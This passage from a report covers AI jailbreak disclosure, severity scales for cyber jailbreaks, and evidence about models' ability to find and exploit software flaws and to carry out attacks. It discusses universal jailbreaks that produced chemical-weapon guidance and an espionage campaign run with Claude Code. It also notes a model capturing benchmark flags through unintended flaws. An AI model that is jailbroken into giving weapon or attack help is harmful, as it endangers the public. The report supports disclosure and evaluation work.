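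Anthropic's cyber programme has looser terms. Participants sign no NDA, may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of the pressure it came under in June, not because they are less dangerous. Another possible reason is that publishing a software flaw does less damage once it has a patch, while instructions for a biological weapon stay useful after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them. This justifies keeping the prompts and answers from biological jailbreaks secret, but not forbidding researchers to say that a jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it.

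They also argue that a researcher who cannot or will not join a bounty has nowhere safe to report a chemical or biological jailbreak. This seems too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a public form for universal biological jailbreaks in January 2026, and whose May bounty policy invited emails about any jailbreak. But a researcher who has somewhere to send a report may still not get a substantive reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

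Such silence might mean that a safety team is understaffed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute, since a written record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence of this. Researchers also face legal uncertainty. Testing for harmful answers can break a company's usage rules, and a bug bounty's promise not to sue may not cover jailbreaks if the bounty excludes them. Anthropic's promise, for example, covers people who research vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy".

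Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to accept reports all year, limit their NDAs, share data about jailbreaks with one another and publish the criteria by which they grade severity. An independent expert would hear appeals against a grade. In the longer run they propose a clearinghouse, modeled on CERT/CC's work on software flaws, that would receive and grade reports, tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and pay researchers from a fund supplied by the developers.

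The open-source tool FLARE-AI is an early step in this direction. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released it in July 2026. It sends reports of flaws in AI systems directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, so researchers don't need a personal contact at each company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the tool depends on developers choosing to respond. It also can't help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

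### How CVSS scores a software flaw

Coordinators usually start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) when deciding which reports of software flaws to handle first. CVSS, which belongs to FIRST, an international association of security response teams, scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much an exploit would damage the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data.

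The library's missing check shows how version 3.1 does this. Someone can exploit the flaw over the internet (0.85), without special conditions (0.77), with an ordinary member's login (0.62) and without another person having to click on anything (0.85). The formula multiplies these numbers by a constant:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84

The attacker can read data but not change or delete it. If the scorer considers this a limited loss of secrecy, its value is 0.22:

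Impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41

The sum is 4.25, which CVSS rounds up to 4.3, a medium score. A scorer who thinks reading habits are highly sensitive would use 0.56 instead of 0.22 and get 6.5, which is still medium. Version 4.0 replaced this formula with a table based on experts' rankings, but scorers still answer similar questions.

Scorers can disagree, so FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* requires anyone who publishes a score to include the string of choices behind it. A reader given a score of 6.5 can then see that the scorer rated the loss of confidentiality as high, and can recalculate the score with a different rating.

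Security teams have learned not to rely on the CVSS score alone. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity reduced risk no more than fixing them at random. A base score describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, but not whether anyone is trying to exploit it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) therefore estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has also stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses SSVC, a decision process that considers more of the circumstances.

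### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July 2026. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic's explanation of the draft gives these descriptions of what scores low and high:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can already do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
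| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

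The grader considers expertise in hacking when scoring capability gain, and expertise in prompting language models when scoring ease of weaponization. For capability gain, output that would help a professional hacker scores higher than output that would help only a beginner, and the score falls if an expert has to pick out a few good answers from many bad ones. A jailbreak might need a very skilled prompter and still produce an attack that would impress a professional hacker.

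The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while one that produces a harmless SQL injection example found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

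The factors behind expected harm multiply, but their scores can be added if the scale is logarithmic. For example, a jailbreak that does twice as much damage per attack as another and reaches ten times as many attackers does 20 times as much harm, and log 2 + log 10 = log 20. Anthropic calls its levels only "logarithmic in spirit", so the total is a rough guide.

Under the draft, a capability gain of zero ends the scoring, and the finding is rated CJS-0. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does no extra harm, however many people know about it, but simply adding the scores would still give it points for being easy to find. A zero on another axis does not end the scoring, so a jailbreak that scores zero for breadth because it works on only one vulnerability could still reach a higher level.

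Graders may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has already revealed something severe, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak; and the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed ones. The draft does not make clear whether a grader may raise a finding that stopped at CJS-0.

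### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic's main example of capability gain is a jailbreak that gets an imaginary model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, software that records what other programs do. In December 2021, people discovered that an attacker could get Log4j to record a line of text written to make it contact the attacker's server and run code from there. *Log4shell*, a paper from the NDSS security symposium, describes the mechanism. The flaw has a CVSS base score of 10.

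Anthropic rates the jailbreak as severe if it happens in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the flaw, and as CJS-0 if it happens today, even though the model does the same thing both times.

The flaw itself remained dangerous. Its CVSS base score is still 10, because that score doesn't depend on who knows about the flaw. On February 11, 2024, more than two years after the discovery, its EPSS score was 0.976, higher than that of 99.998% of all scored vulnerabilities, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*. Attackers were thus almost certain to try the flaw in the following month, but they didn't need a jailbroken model to learn about it.

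A CJS level therefore describes what a jailbreak adds on a particular date. Of the two ratings, only the CJS level is relevant to deciding whether to withdraw a model, and only the CVSS score is relevant to deciding whether to patch Log4j.

Like most measures of uplift, the severity level doesn't count how much the model helps defenders. Log4j's maintainers could have used the same model to patch the flaw before an attacker exploited it.

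### The CNAS axes

CNAS proposed its own way to judge severity on June 26, a few days before Anthropic announced that it was drafting a scale. It suggested that the US government rate jailbreaks on these axes:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one domain or for many in several domains.
- **Depth:** whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
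- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting content is, from things that are already available to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

CNAS's "unlocks" is close to "capability gain" in Anthropic's draft, since both depend on what attackers could already do. CNAS's "diffusion" resembles Anthropic's "discoverability", but CNAS also distinguishes between publishing a general technique and publishing a prompt that anyone can copy. Anthropic's draft puts part of that difference under "ease of weaponization". CNAS's "universality" extends across domains, so a jailbreak that works for both malware and nerve agents rates higher than one that works only for malware, while Anthropic's "breadth" counts only offensive cyber tasks.

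Anthropic's draft has no direct equivalent of CNAS's depth axis. Depth matters because an answer to one question is only a small part of most cyberattacks, while an agent that stays jailbroken for hours could carry out many of the steps itself. The UK AI Security Institute extended its jailbreak of Fable 5 from single exchanges to agentic work. A grader using CNAS's axes would have recorded a clear increase in severity, but one using Anthropic's scale could reflect it only indirectly, for example by giving more points for ease of weaponization because the model was doing more of the work.

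CNAS offers no points, levels or formula, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree on overall severity. Its proposal goes further than Anthropic's in linking severity to a response. Under it, a government could ask the developer to patch one jailbreak, require broader changes to the safeguards, limit access to users with verified identities or cut off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

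0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, rates jailbreaks on a different scale, from 0 to 10. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) explains that the rating draws on "fidelity" scores, which measure how much prohibited content a model produces on subjects such as illegal drugs and chemical threats. An answer that repeats a public textbook could therefore score as high as one that nobody could have found elsewhere. Fidelity is easier to score automatically than capability gain, because scoring it doesn't require knowing what other tools can do.

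### Problems with the draft scale

Developers rate the severity of jailbreaks in their own models, and a company that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to rate a jailbreak as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers already contest severity and use different, unpublished criteria, so one company may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another shows little interest in it. Anthropic's biological bounty, for example, pays according to an internal rubric at its "sole criteria and discretion". A published scale is an improvement because outsiders can repeat the grading, and the floor rule stops executives from lowering an inconvenient result. But the rule doesn't stop a grader from giving low scores on the four axes, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but also want independent appeals, with published figures on how often a company overrules them.

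A rival's release can also lower a jailbreak's rating. Suppose a jailbreak lets a model find flaws that no other model can find, and the model's developer rates the jailbreak as critical. A month later, another company releases a model that finds the same flaws for anyone who asks. If the developer graded the jailbreak again, the capability gain would be zero, even though attackers would be more dangerous. The floor rule would not prevent the lower rating, because the new calculation would produce a lower level.

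Anthropic in effect replies with the Log4Shell example, which it designed to show that ratings should change with the baseline. A rating that changes this way makes sense if it is meant to show what a developer would achieve by blocking the jailbreak, but it would be misleading as a measure of the danger to the public. Publishing the date, the comparison tools and all four scores with each rating would make the difference visible. FIRST similarly requires CVSS users to publish their choices.

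**Graders may disagree about what to score.** They could give the technique in Amazon's report almost any score on the scale. A grader who scores only the reported outputs would stop at CJS-0, because Anthropic found that weaker models could match them. An official who believed that the technique gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities would score it high on capability gain and perhaps on breadth. The scale doesn't settle which of them is right, but it makes clear that they disagree about a testable fact.

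A jailbreak scores zero on discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it secret and gets the full score once it is public. Its severity rating can therefore rise because its finder lost patience with the developer and published it. This makes sense for a company deciding how quickly to act, because a public jailbreak is more urgent. But if companies based rewards on the same scale, they would pay less to researchers who responsibly kept a jailbreak secret than to those who published theirs.

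Resilient Cyber mainly criticises the scale for ignoring where the model is running. The same text might jailbreak both a customer-service chatbot and an agent that controls a company's servers, but the second jailbreak could do far more damage. CVSS lets organisations adjust a score to their own circumstances, and a jailbreak scale could do the same. Resilient Cyber doubts that this would help much, because most organisations never made the adjustments for CVSS.

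The draft also covers only cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and explosives, and the scale cannot be used to rate such jailbreaks. Extending it to them would take more than a new list of tasks, because a grader can check whether a scanner detects Log4Shell but cannot safely or legally test whether instructions would produce a working biological weapon.

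It isn't clear who should maintain the scale. CNAS would have US agencies assess severity, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse. Resilient Cyber argues that companies should not own a scale that rates their own products, and suggests moving it to a body such as OWASP. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026 and covers a wider range of problems, including poisoned training data and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA.

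On November 28, 2026, Anthropic's page still described the CJS scale as an early draft, and Anthropic was still inviting comments on it. No company or government appears to have announced adopting it by then, and Anthropic does not seem to have published a revision.

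## How practitioners check claims about a model's hacking ability

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-days "in every major operating system and every major web browser". Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair important software first. To judge such a claim, a practitioner has to find out what "found" means, because it could describe anything from a suspicious line of code to a tested break-in. The usual questions are:

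- Was the flaw new? The model may have seen it in its training data, or somebody may already have reported it.
- Was it real, and could an attacker reach it? Programs contain errors that no outside input can trigger.
- How severe was it, and who decided that?
- How many false reports came with it?
- What hints, tools, source code and human help did the model have?
- Was the target defended?
- How much did the whole search cost, including the attempts that failed?
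- Could other models or ordinary tools have done the same?

### How Anthropic searched for flaws

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, started Claude Code with Mythos Preview and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be and ran the program to test its guesses. It then reported either that it had found nothing or a flaw with a proof of concept. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy read the reports and filtered out trivial ones.

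The model therefore had source code and debugging tools, but no hint about where to find a particular flaw. For most findings, nobody helped it after the first prompt, but Anthropic's researchers worked with it to make some of its browser attacks more severe.

Carlini and colleagues looked for unknown flaws to rule out memorised answers, but somebody else may have found the same flaw privately. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* compares the credits for an April 2026 release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE, a company that sells a competing AI scanner, received credit for five flaws. Anthropic received credit for one, which AISLE says it had already reported.

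Most of the flaws that Anthropic described were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. A standard tool, AddressSanitizer, detects these errors when they happen, so false reports are easy to filter out. All 112 such reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced about Firefox proved correct. No comparable tool exists for logic flaws, such as the missing check on the library's website, because they don't cause an error that a computer could detect.

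The details of Anthropic's examples show how much "found" can cover:

| Software | What the flaw allows | Whether the model built an attack that takes control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Crashing a machine remotely | No, the flaw only causes a crash |
| FFmpeg, a video library | Crashing the program | No, and Anthropic thinks it would be difficult |
| An unnamed program that runs virtual machines | Crashing the host, and possibly more | No |
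| FreeBSD, an operating system | Taking full control of some servers over the internet | Yes, without human help |
| Linux, remote flaws | Corrupting memory from another machine | No, despite several thousand scans |
| Linux, local flaws | Taking full control from an ordinary account | Yes, in nearly a dozen cases |

Anthropic says it tested all of its attacks with the target's defences switched on. In FreeBSD, the defences were less of an obstacle than this suggests, because the usual protections did not apply to the faulty code. On Linux, several layers of defence stopped every remote attack.

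The search that found the OpenBSD flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years, took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000. It also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

In April, more than 99% of the flaws had no patch, so Anthropic couldn't safely describe them and published hashes of some reports instead. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Changing the document changes the string, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic has not rewritten a report. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, cites the hashes in *Mythos* to answer people who accuse Anthropic of lying about the number of flaws. The hashes are good evidence that the reports existed, but a mistaken report would have a hash too, so they are not evidence that the reports were correct.

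### Who confirmed the findings

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found in open-source software. On November 2, 2026, it gave these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates proposed by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
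| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. This is a high rate, but Anthropic engaged the firms, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "valid" includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The rate also may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first. Anthropic reported 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. In November it lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings had turned out to duplicate its other findings.

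A patch is stronger evidence than a firm's verdict, because it shows that the software's maintainers thought the problem worth fixing. After the May figures, Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* counted 97 patches at the time. The November total is more than six times as high, but still only 12% of the reported findings. The other 88% may also be real flaws, because patching takes time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

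Reviewers have confirmed the model's severity ratings less often than its claims that flaws exist. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the model's ratings with those of maintainers for findings that had both. The model rated 91.5% of these as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

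These samples differ, so the figures don't show that the ratings got worse. Maintainers may give lower ratings because they know how people use their software, or because a critical flaw embarrasses them. Either way, "thousands of critical flaws" is a much weaker claim when the model assigned the severity ratings.

Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, also found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. He doubted the rate of valid findings because the public ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That argument is weak because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to the report changes its hash.

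### What maintainers saw

FreeBSD's maintainers issued an advisory for the remote flaw on March 26. AISLE counts it as one of three FreeBSD advisories credited to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical, and considered the model's rate of false reports better than that of human testers.

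By contrast, the security team for curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities that a Mythos scan had reported as "confirmed". Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that someone with access to the model scanned 178,000 lines of code for the project. The vulnerability that the team accepted, after several hours of checking, was of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug with no effect on security. The scan also described about 20 other bugs, and hardly any of these were false reports.

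Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone. That would explain a short list from any scanner, but it doesn't fully explain Mythos's short list, because AISLE says it scanned the code again after curl had fixed the flaw Mythos found, and found six more that received CVE numbers. One project can't settle how Mythos compares with other tools, and Stenberg acknowledges that Mythos may do better elsewhere. He also thinks all modern AI models are far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

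Curl's maintainers used to receive so many worthless AI-written reports that they closed their bug bounty. From about March 2026, the reports became much better and more frequent. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The maintainers had already confirmed a record 12 vulnerabilities for the next release, with half the release cycle left.

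A model can now write a detailed, polished report about a flaw that doesn't exist, so maintainers can no longer treat detail and good writing as signs that the author understood the code, and have to test the claim itself. Curl's team verifies the claim, judges how much it matters, writes a patch and works out when the bug entered the code. The Mythos results show two common reasons for rejecting a report: the program is behaving as documented, or the bug has no security consequences. Garrity adds that maintainers need to ask whether an attacker can reach the code, whether somebody has already reported the flaw, and whether it lies outside the project's security boundary.

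A report can pass these tests and still describe a minor problem. Another AI scanner sent curl 45 findings, and 41 identified real problems, but Stenberg called their severity trivial and considered leaving the scheme. The most recent curl vulnerability rated high dates from October 2023, and none since has been rated above medium.

### Whether other models can find the same flaws

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, AISLE had tested cheap models on the announcement's main examples. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the faulty FreeBSD function and some context about where its data came from. All eight identified the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one model fully explained it. AISLE's prompt had also told the models to consider what happens when the numbers in the code wrap around, which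 is the key to that flaw.

A reader then suggested testing the models on the corrected FreeBSD code. Fort ran six models three times on each version. The models reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code, and only one model was right every time. A program that flagged all code as vulnerable would also have scored perfectly on the faulty version.

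Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* removed most of the help. It gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing a flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times each. None correctly identified the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw. Vidoc Security got better results from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with a workflow that split files into chunks and had the model examine each one. According to *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns*, a summary of its work, both models found the FreeBSD flaw in three out of three runs, and Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD one.

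Semgrep and Vidoc Security used some of the same models, so much of the difference in their results must come from the prompts and the software around the models. Fort also concludes that the system matters more than the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells such a system, but an independent blogger found some support for it.

clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran AISLE's published scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models small enough for a home computer. With one of them, Gemma 4 31B, the scanner proposed 157 candidates and labelled 30 as valid. The blogger read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the flaw he was looking for. When he repeated the scan of the faulty file, the model caught the flaw in 17 out of 17 runs, so its first miss had been bad luck. Asking the same model to check whether an attacker could reach each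 flaw cut the 30 findings to five. The entire experiment cost about $12.

These tests make it hard to argue that only Mythos Preview could have found the FreeBSD flaw. They are weaker evidence about the rest of Anthropic's claim, because each tester knew which flaw to look for and could stop when the model found it. A maintainer facing 30 reports doesn't know which one is real. A fair comparison would give each model the same unfamiliar code and the same budget, then count the new flaws and the false reports.

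The ranking may also depend on the kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested how well models find flaws like the missing check on the library's website. Mythos came 15th out of 17 in the share of known flaws it found. Semgrep cautions that it scored Mythos by a different method from the others, and that Mythos was running in a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw at once.

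### From a flaw to a working attack

In its defence of Anthropic, Semgrep argues that the biggest advance was in writing exploits. The evidence for this is stronger. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. The exploits ran in a JavaScript shell, which runs the engine without the rest of the browser, so they were not complete attacks on Firefox users.

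Two benchmarks from university researchers and their partners measure exploit writing directly. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives the vulnerable program and the patch, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. Software then checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running the attacker's code, with V8's internal defences on. Mythos Preview reached the last of these on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model reached it, on two flaws, using a proprietary set of tools.

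ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, Linux and other software. Its standard test gives the model a description and a demonstration of the flaw, allows two hours, and switches off some usual defences. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. It captured another 69 flags by using a flaw other than the intended one. Testers have to decide whether to count those cases, even though a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

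Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, but ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts. Together, the benchmarks support the claim that Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models at writing exploits in the spring of 2026. They don't measure its ability to find flaws, because they give the model the flaw at the start.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

An attacker who has a working exploit still has to get through the rest of the network. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether a model can do this in simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network and takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. The other represents an industrial control system and takes seven steps. The model works alone from a computer with standard penetration-testing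 tools.

The institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A larger budget requires more money but no extra skill from the person running the model. The best single run completed 22 steps.

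Mythos Preview later completed both networks. The institute's earliest results for it came from a pre-release version that seems to have been noticeably weaker than the one Anthropic launched. Since then, the US and UK institutes have tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It completed The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed, after the evaluators gave it initial access to the network. One success in 10 attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. By December, two OpenAI models had completed the institute's hardest network.

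The Last Ones is a deliberately vulnerable test network with no defenders. A model can make noisy mistakes, retry a failed step dozens of times and leave traces without losing access. In a defended network, any of these could end the attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps, an attacker who could otherwise complete every step would succeed only about 19% of the time. But the results can't simply be scaled down to estimate a model's chances against real defenders, because the model might learn to be quieter if the test penalised noise.

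The results apply more directly to organisations with weak security and nobody monitoring their networks. They also show that a model can keep track of a long attack and combine many techniques, which was in doubt until 2026.

### Why different tests give different answers

Capture-the-flag challenges test whether a model can solve a contained problem with a known solution. They are easy to run and repeat, but many are now too easy for good models. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge on the first try, according to Rathod (2026).

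Scenario tests show whether a model can choose and combine techniques to reach a goal. The security company Irregular builds its scenarios from real incidents. Its *CyScenarioBench* explains that researchers work out what decisions the attackers made and under what constraints, turn these into a tree of possible moves, and build a new network where the same kinds of decision arise. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex did well on individual security tasks but completed none of the scenarios, so someone who saw only the task results would have overestimated the model's ability to break into a company.

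Counts of real vulnerabilities show that a model can find something people have missed, which no prepared test can prove. But Irregular's *FrontierCyber* argues that such discoveries are not a benchmark, because they depend on the choice of software, the tools, timing and luck, and nobody can repeat them once they are public. The faulty code may also not run in the systems people use. Irregular's solution is to bring real software into a controlled setting. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* applies all three kinds of test to one open-weight model, which did best on the individual tasks.

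The tools a model is given can affect the result as much as the type of test. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far each could get into a corporate network unaided, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the firm then gave the 15th-placed model software for organising an attack, and that model matched Mythos. A ranking of unaided models may therefore be a poor guide to what an attacker with good tools could do.

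### What Kimi's score shows

In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The drop in score from 90.5% to 81% doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. How much this would hinder an attacker depends on why the model fails. If it has an 81% chance of solving any given task and each attempt is independent, two attempts give it a 96% chance, which is better than one attempt by the version that scored 90.5%. If there are instead some tasks it can never solve, retrying them won't help, and the missing material has made some attacks harder.

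The meaning of the percentage also depends on what it counts. The test may have been ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 scored 32% in CAISI's testing. A score on that benchmark can be the average share of the 16 abilities that a model shows, or the share of flaws that it fully exploits. A model that always stopped one step short of running its own code would score over 90% by the first measure and zero by the second.

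Even after the cut, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, so general improvements appear to have outweighed the loss of specialised material. Similarly, Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. It attributes the model's hacking ability to better coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, removing attack material can reduce a model's hacking ability but won't keep it low as models improve.

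The score also applies to the model as Moonshot trained it. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore now train the model further on the material that Moonshot left out. To find out how much protection leaving it out gives, testers would have to do this training themselves, give the model good tools, and measure how much time and money it takes to get back to 90.5%.

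## How practitioners check claims that AI carried out an attack

In a laboratory test, researchers can record everything a model does. After a real attack, the AI company, the victim and the attacker each hold part of the record, and none of them may want to publish it. An investigator also has to work out what the claim is, because "AI carried out the attack" can mean any of these:

- The attackers used AI for something.
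- AI did most of the work.
- AI made a new kind of attack possible.
- AI raised the number of attacks.

Suppose a gang steals a library's membership list by hand, then asks a chatbot to translate its ransom note. The gang used AI, but AI did little of the work. If the gang instead has an agent carry out the whole break-in through a well-known flaw, AI did most of the work, but the attack isn't new. Neither case can show that AI has increased the number of attacks, because the gang might have attacked the library anyway.

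### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Who has it | What it can show | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account logs | The AI company | What a user asked for and what the model answered | Who the user was, or everything that happened on the victim's network |
| The attackers' files and prompts | Whoever gets hold of their servers, often police or a security company | What the attackers planned and which tools they had | That a particular file played a part in a particular break-in |
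| Code that calls a model | Malware analysts | That the programmer meant the software to use AI | That anyone has attacked with it |
| Timing and volume | The victim, or whoever hosts its systems | That software did the work, and not a person typing | That the software was a language model |
| Indicators of compromise, which are traces that other defenders can search for | Investigators, and anyone they share the traces with | That the same tool or attacker may have been at work elsewhere | Who used the tool, or how much it did |

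Account logs are the most detailed of these, but they exist only if the attacker uses a company-hosted model. Britain's NCSC blames recent attacks partly on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no logs with its developer. A reseller passes customers' requests to a hosted model through its own accounts, so the developer may have logs of the requests without knowing who made them.

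Investigators can collect timing evidence more easily, but it is harder to interpret. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered passwords among the signs of an AI agent. Speed alone is poor evidence, since ordinary scripts have sent thousands of requests a minute for decades. A program that rewrites a failed request to suit the error message looks more like a language model, although a programmer can also write rules that do this for common errors.

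The FBI's indicators include internet addresses, file names and user agents, which are short texts that programs send to websites to identify themselves. Some of the user agents contain "artex", the name of an open-source tool that automates penetration testing. An authorised tester who runs ARTEX could leave the same trace as a criminal, and the FBI warns that attackers may alter or fake their user agents. It also advises defenders to investigate an address before blocking it, because a cloud company may since have reassigned it to a harmless customer.

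### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation by a group the company judged to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

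Anthropic's investigators had the company's own account records, which are strong evidence that the attackers used AI and that it did much more than answer questions. The records are weaker evidence for the percentage of the work done by AI, because Anthropic can see only the work that passes through its model. The total would leave out any time the attackers spent building the software that directed the agents, or working with other tools.

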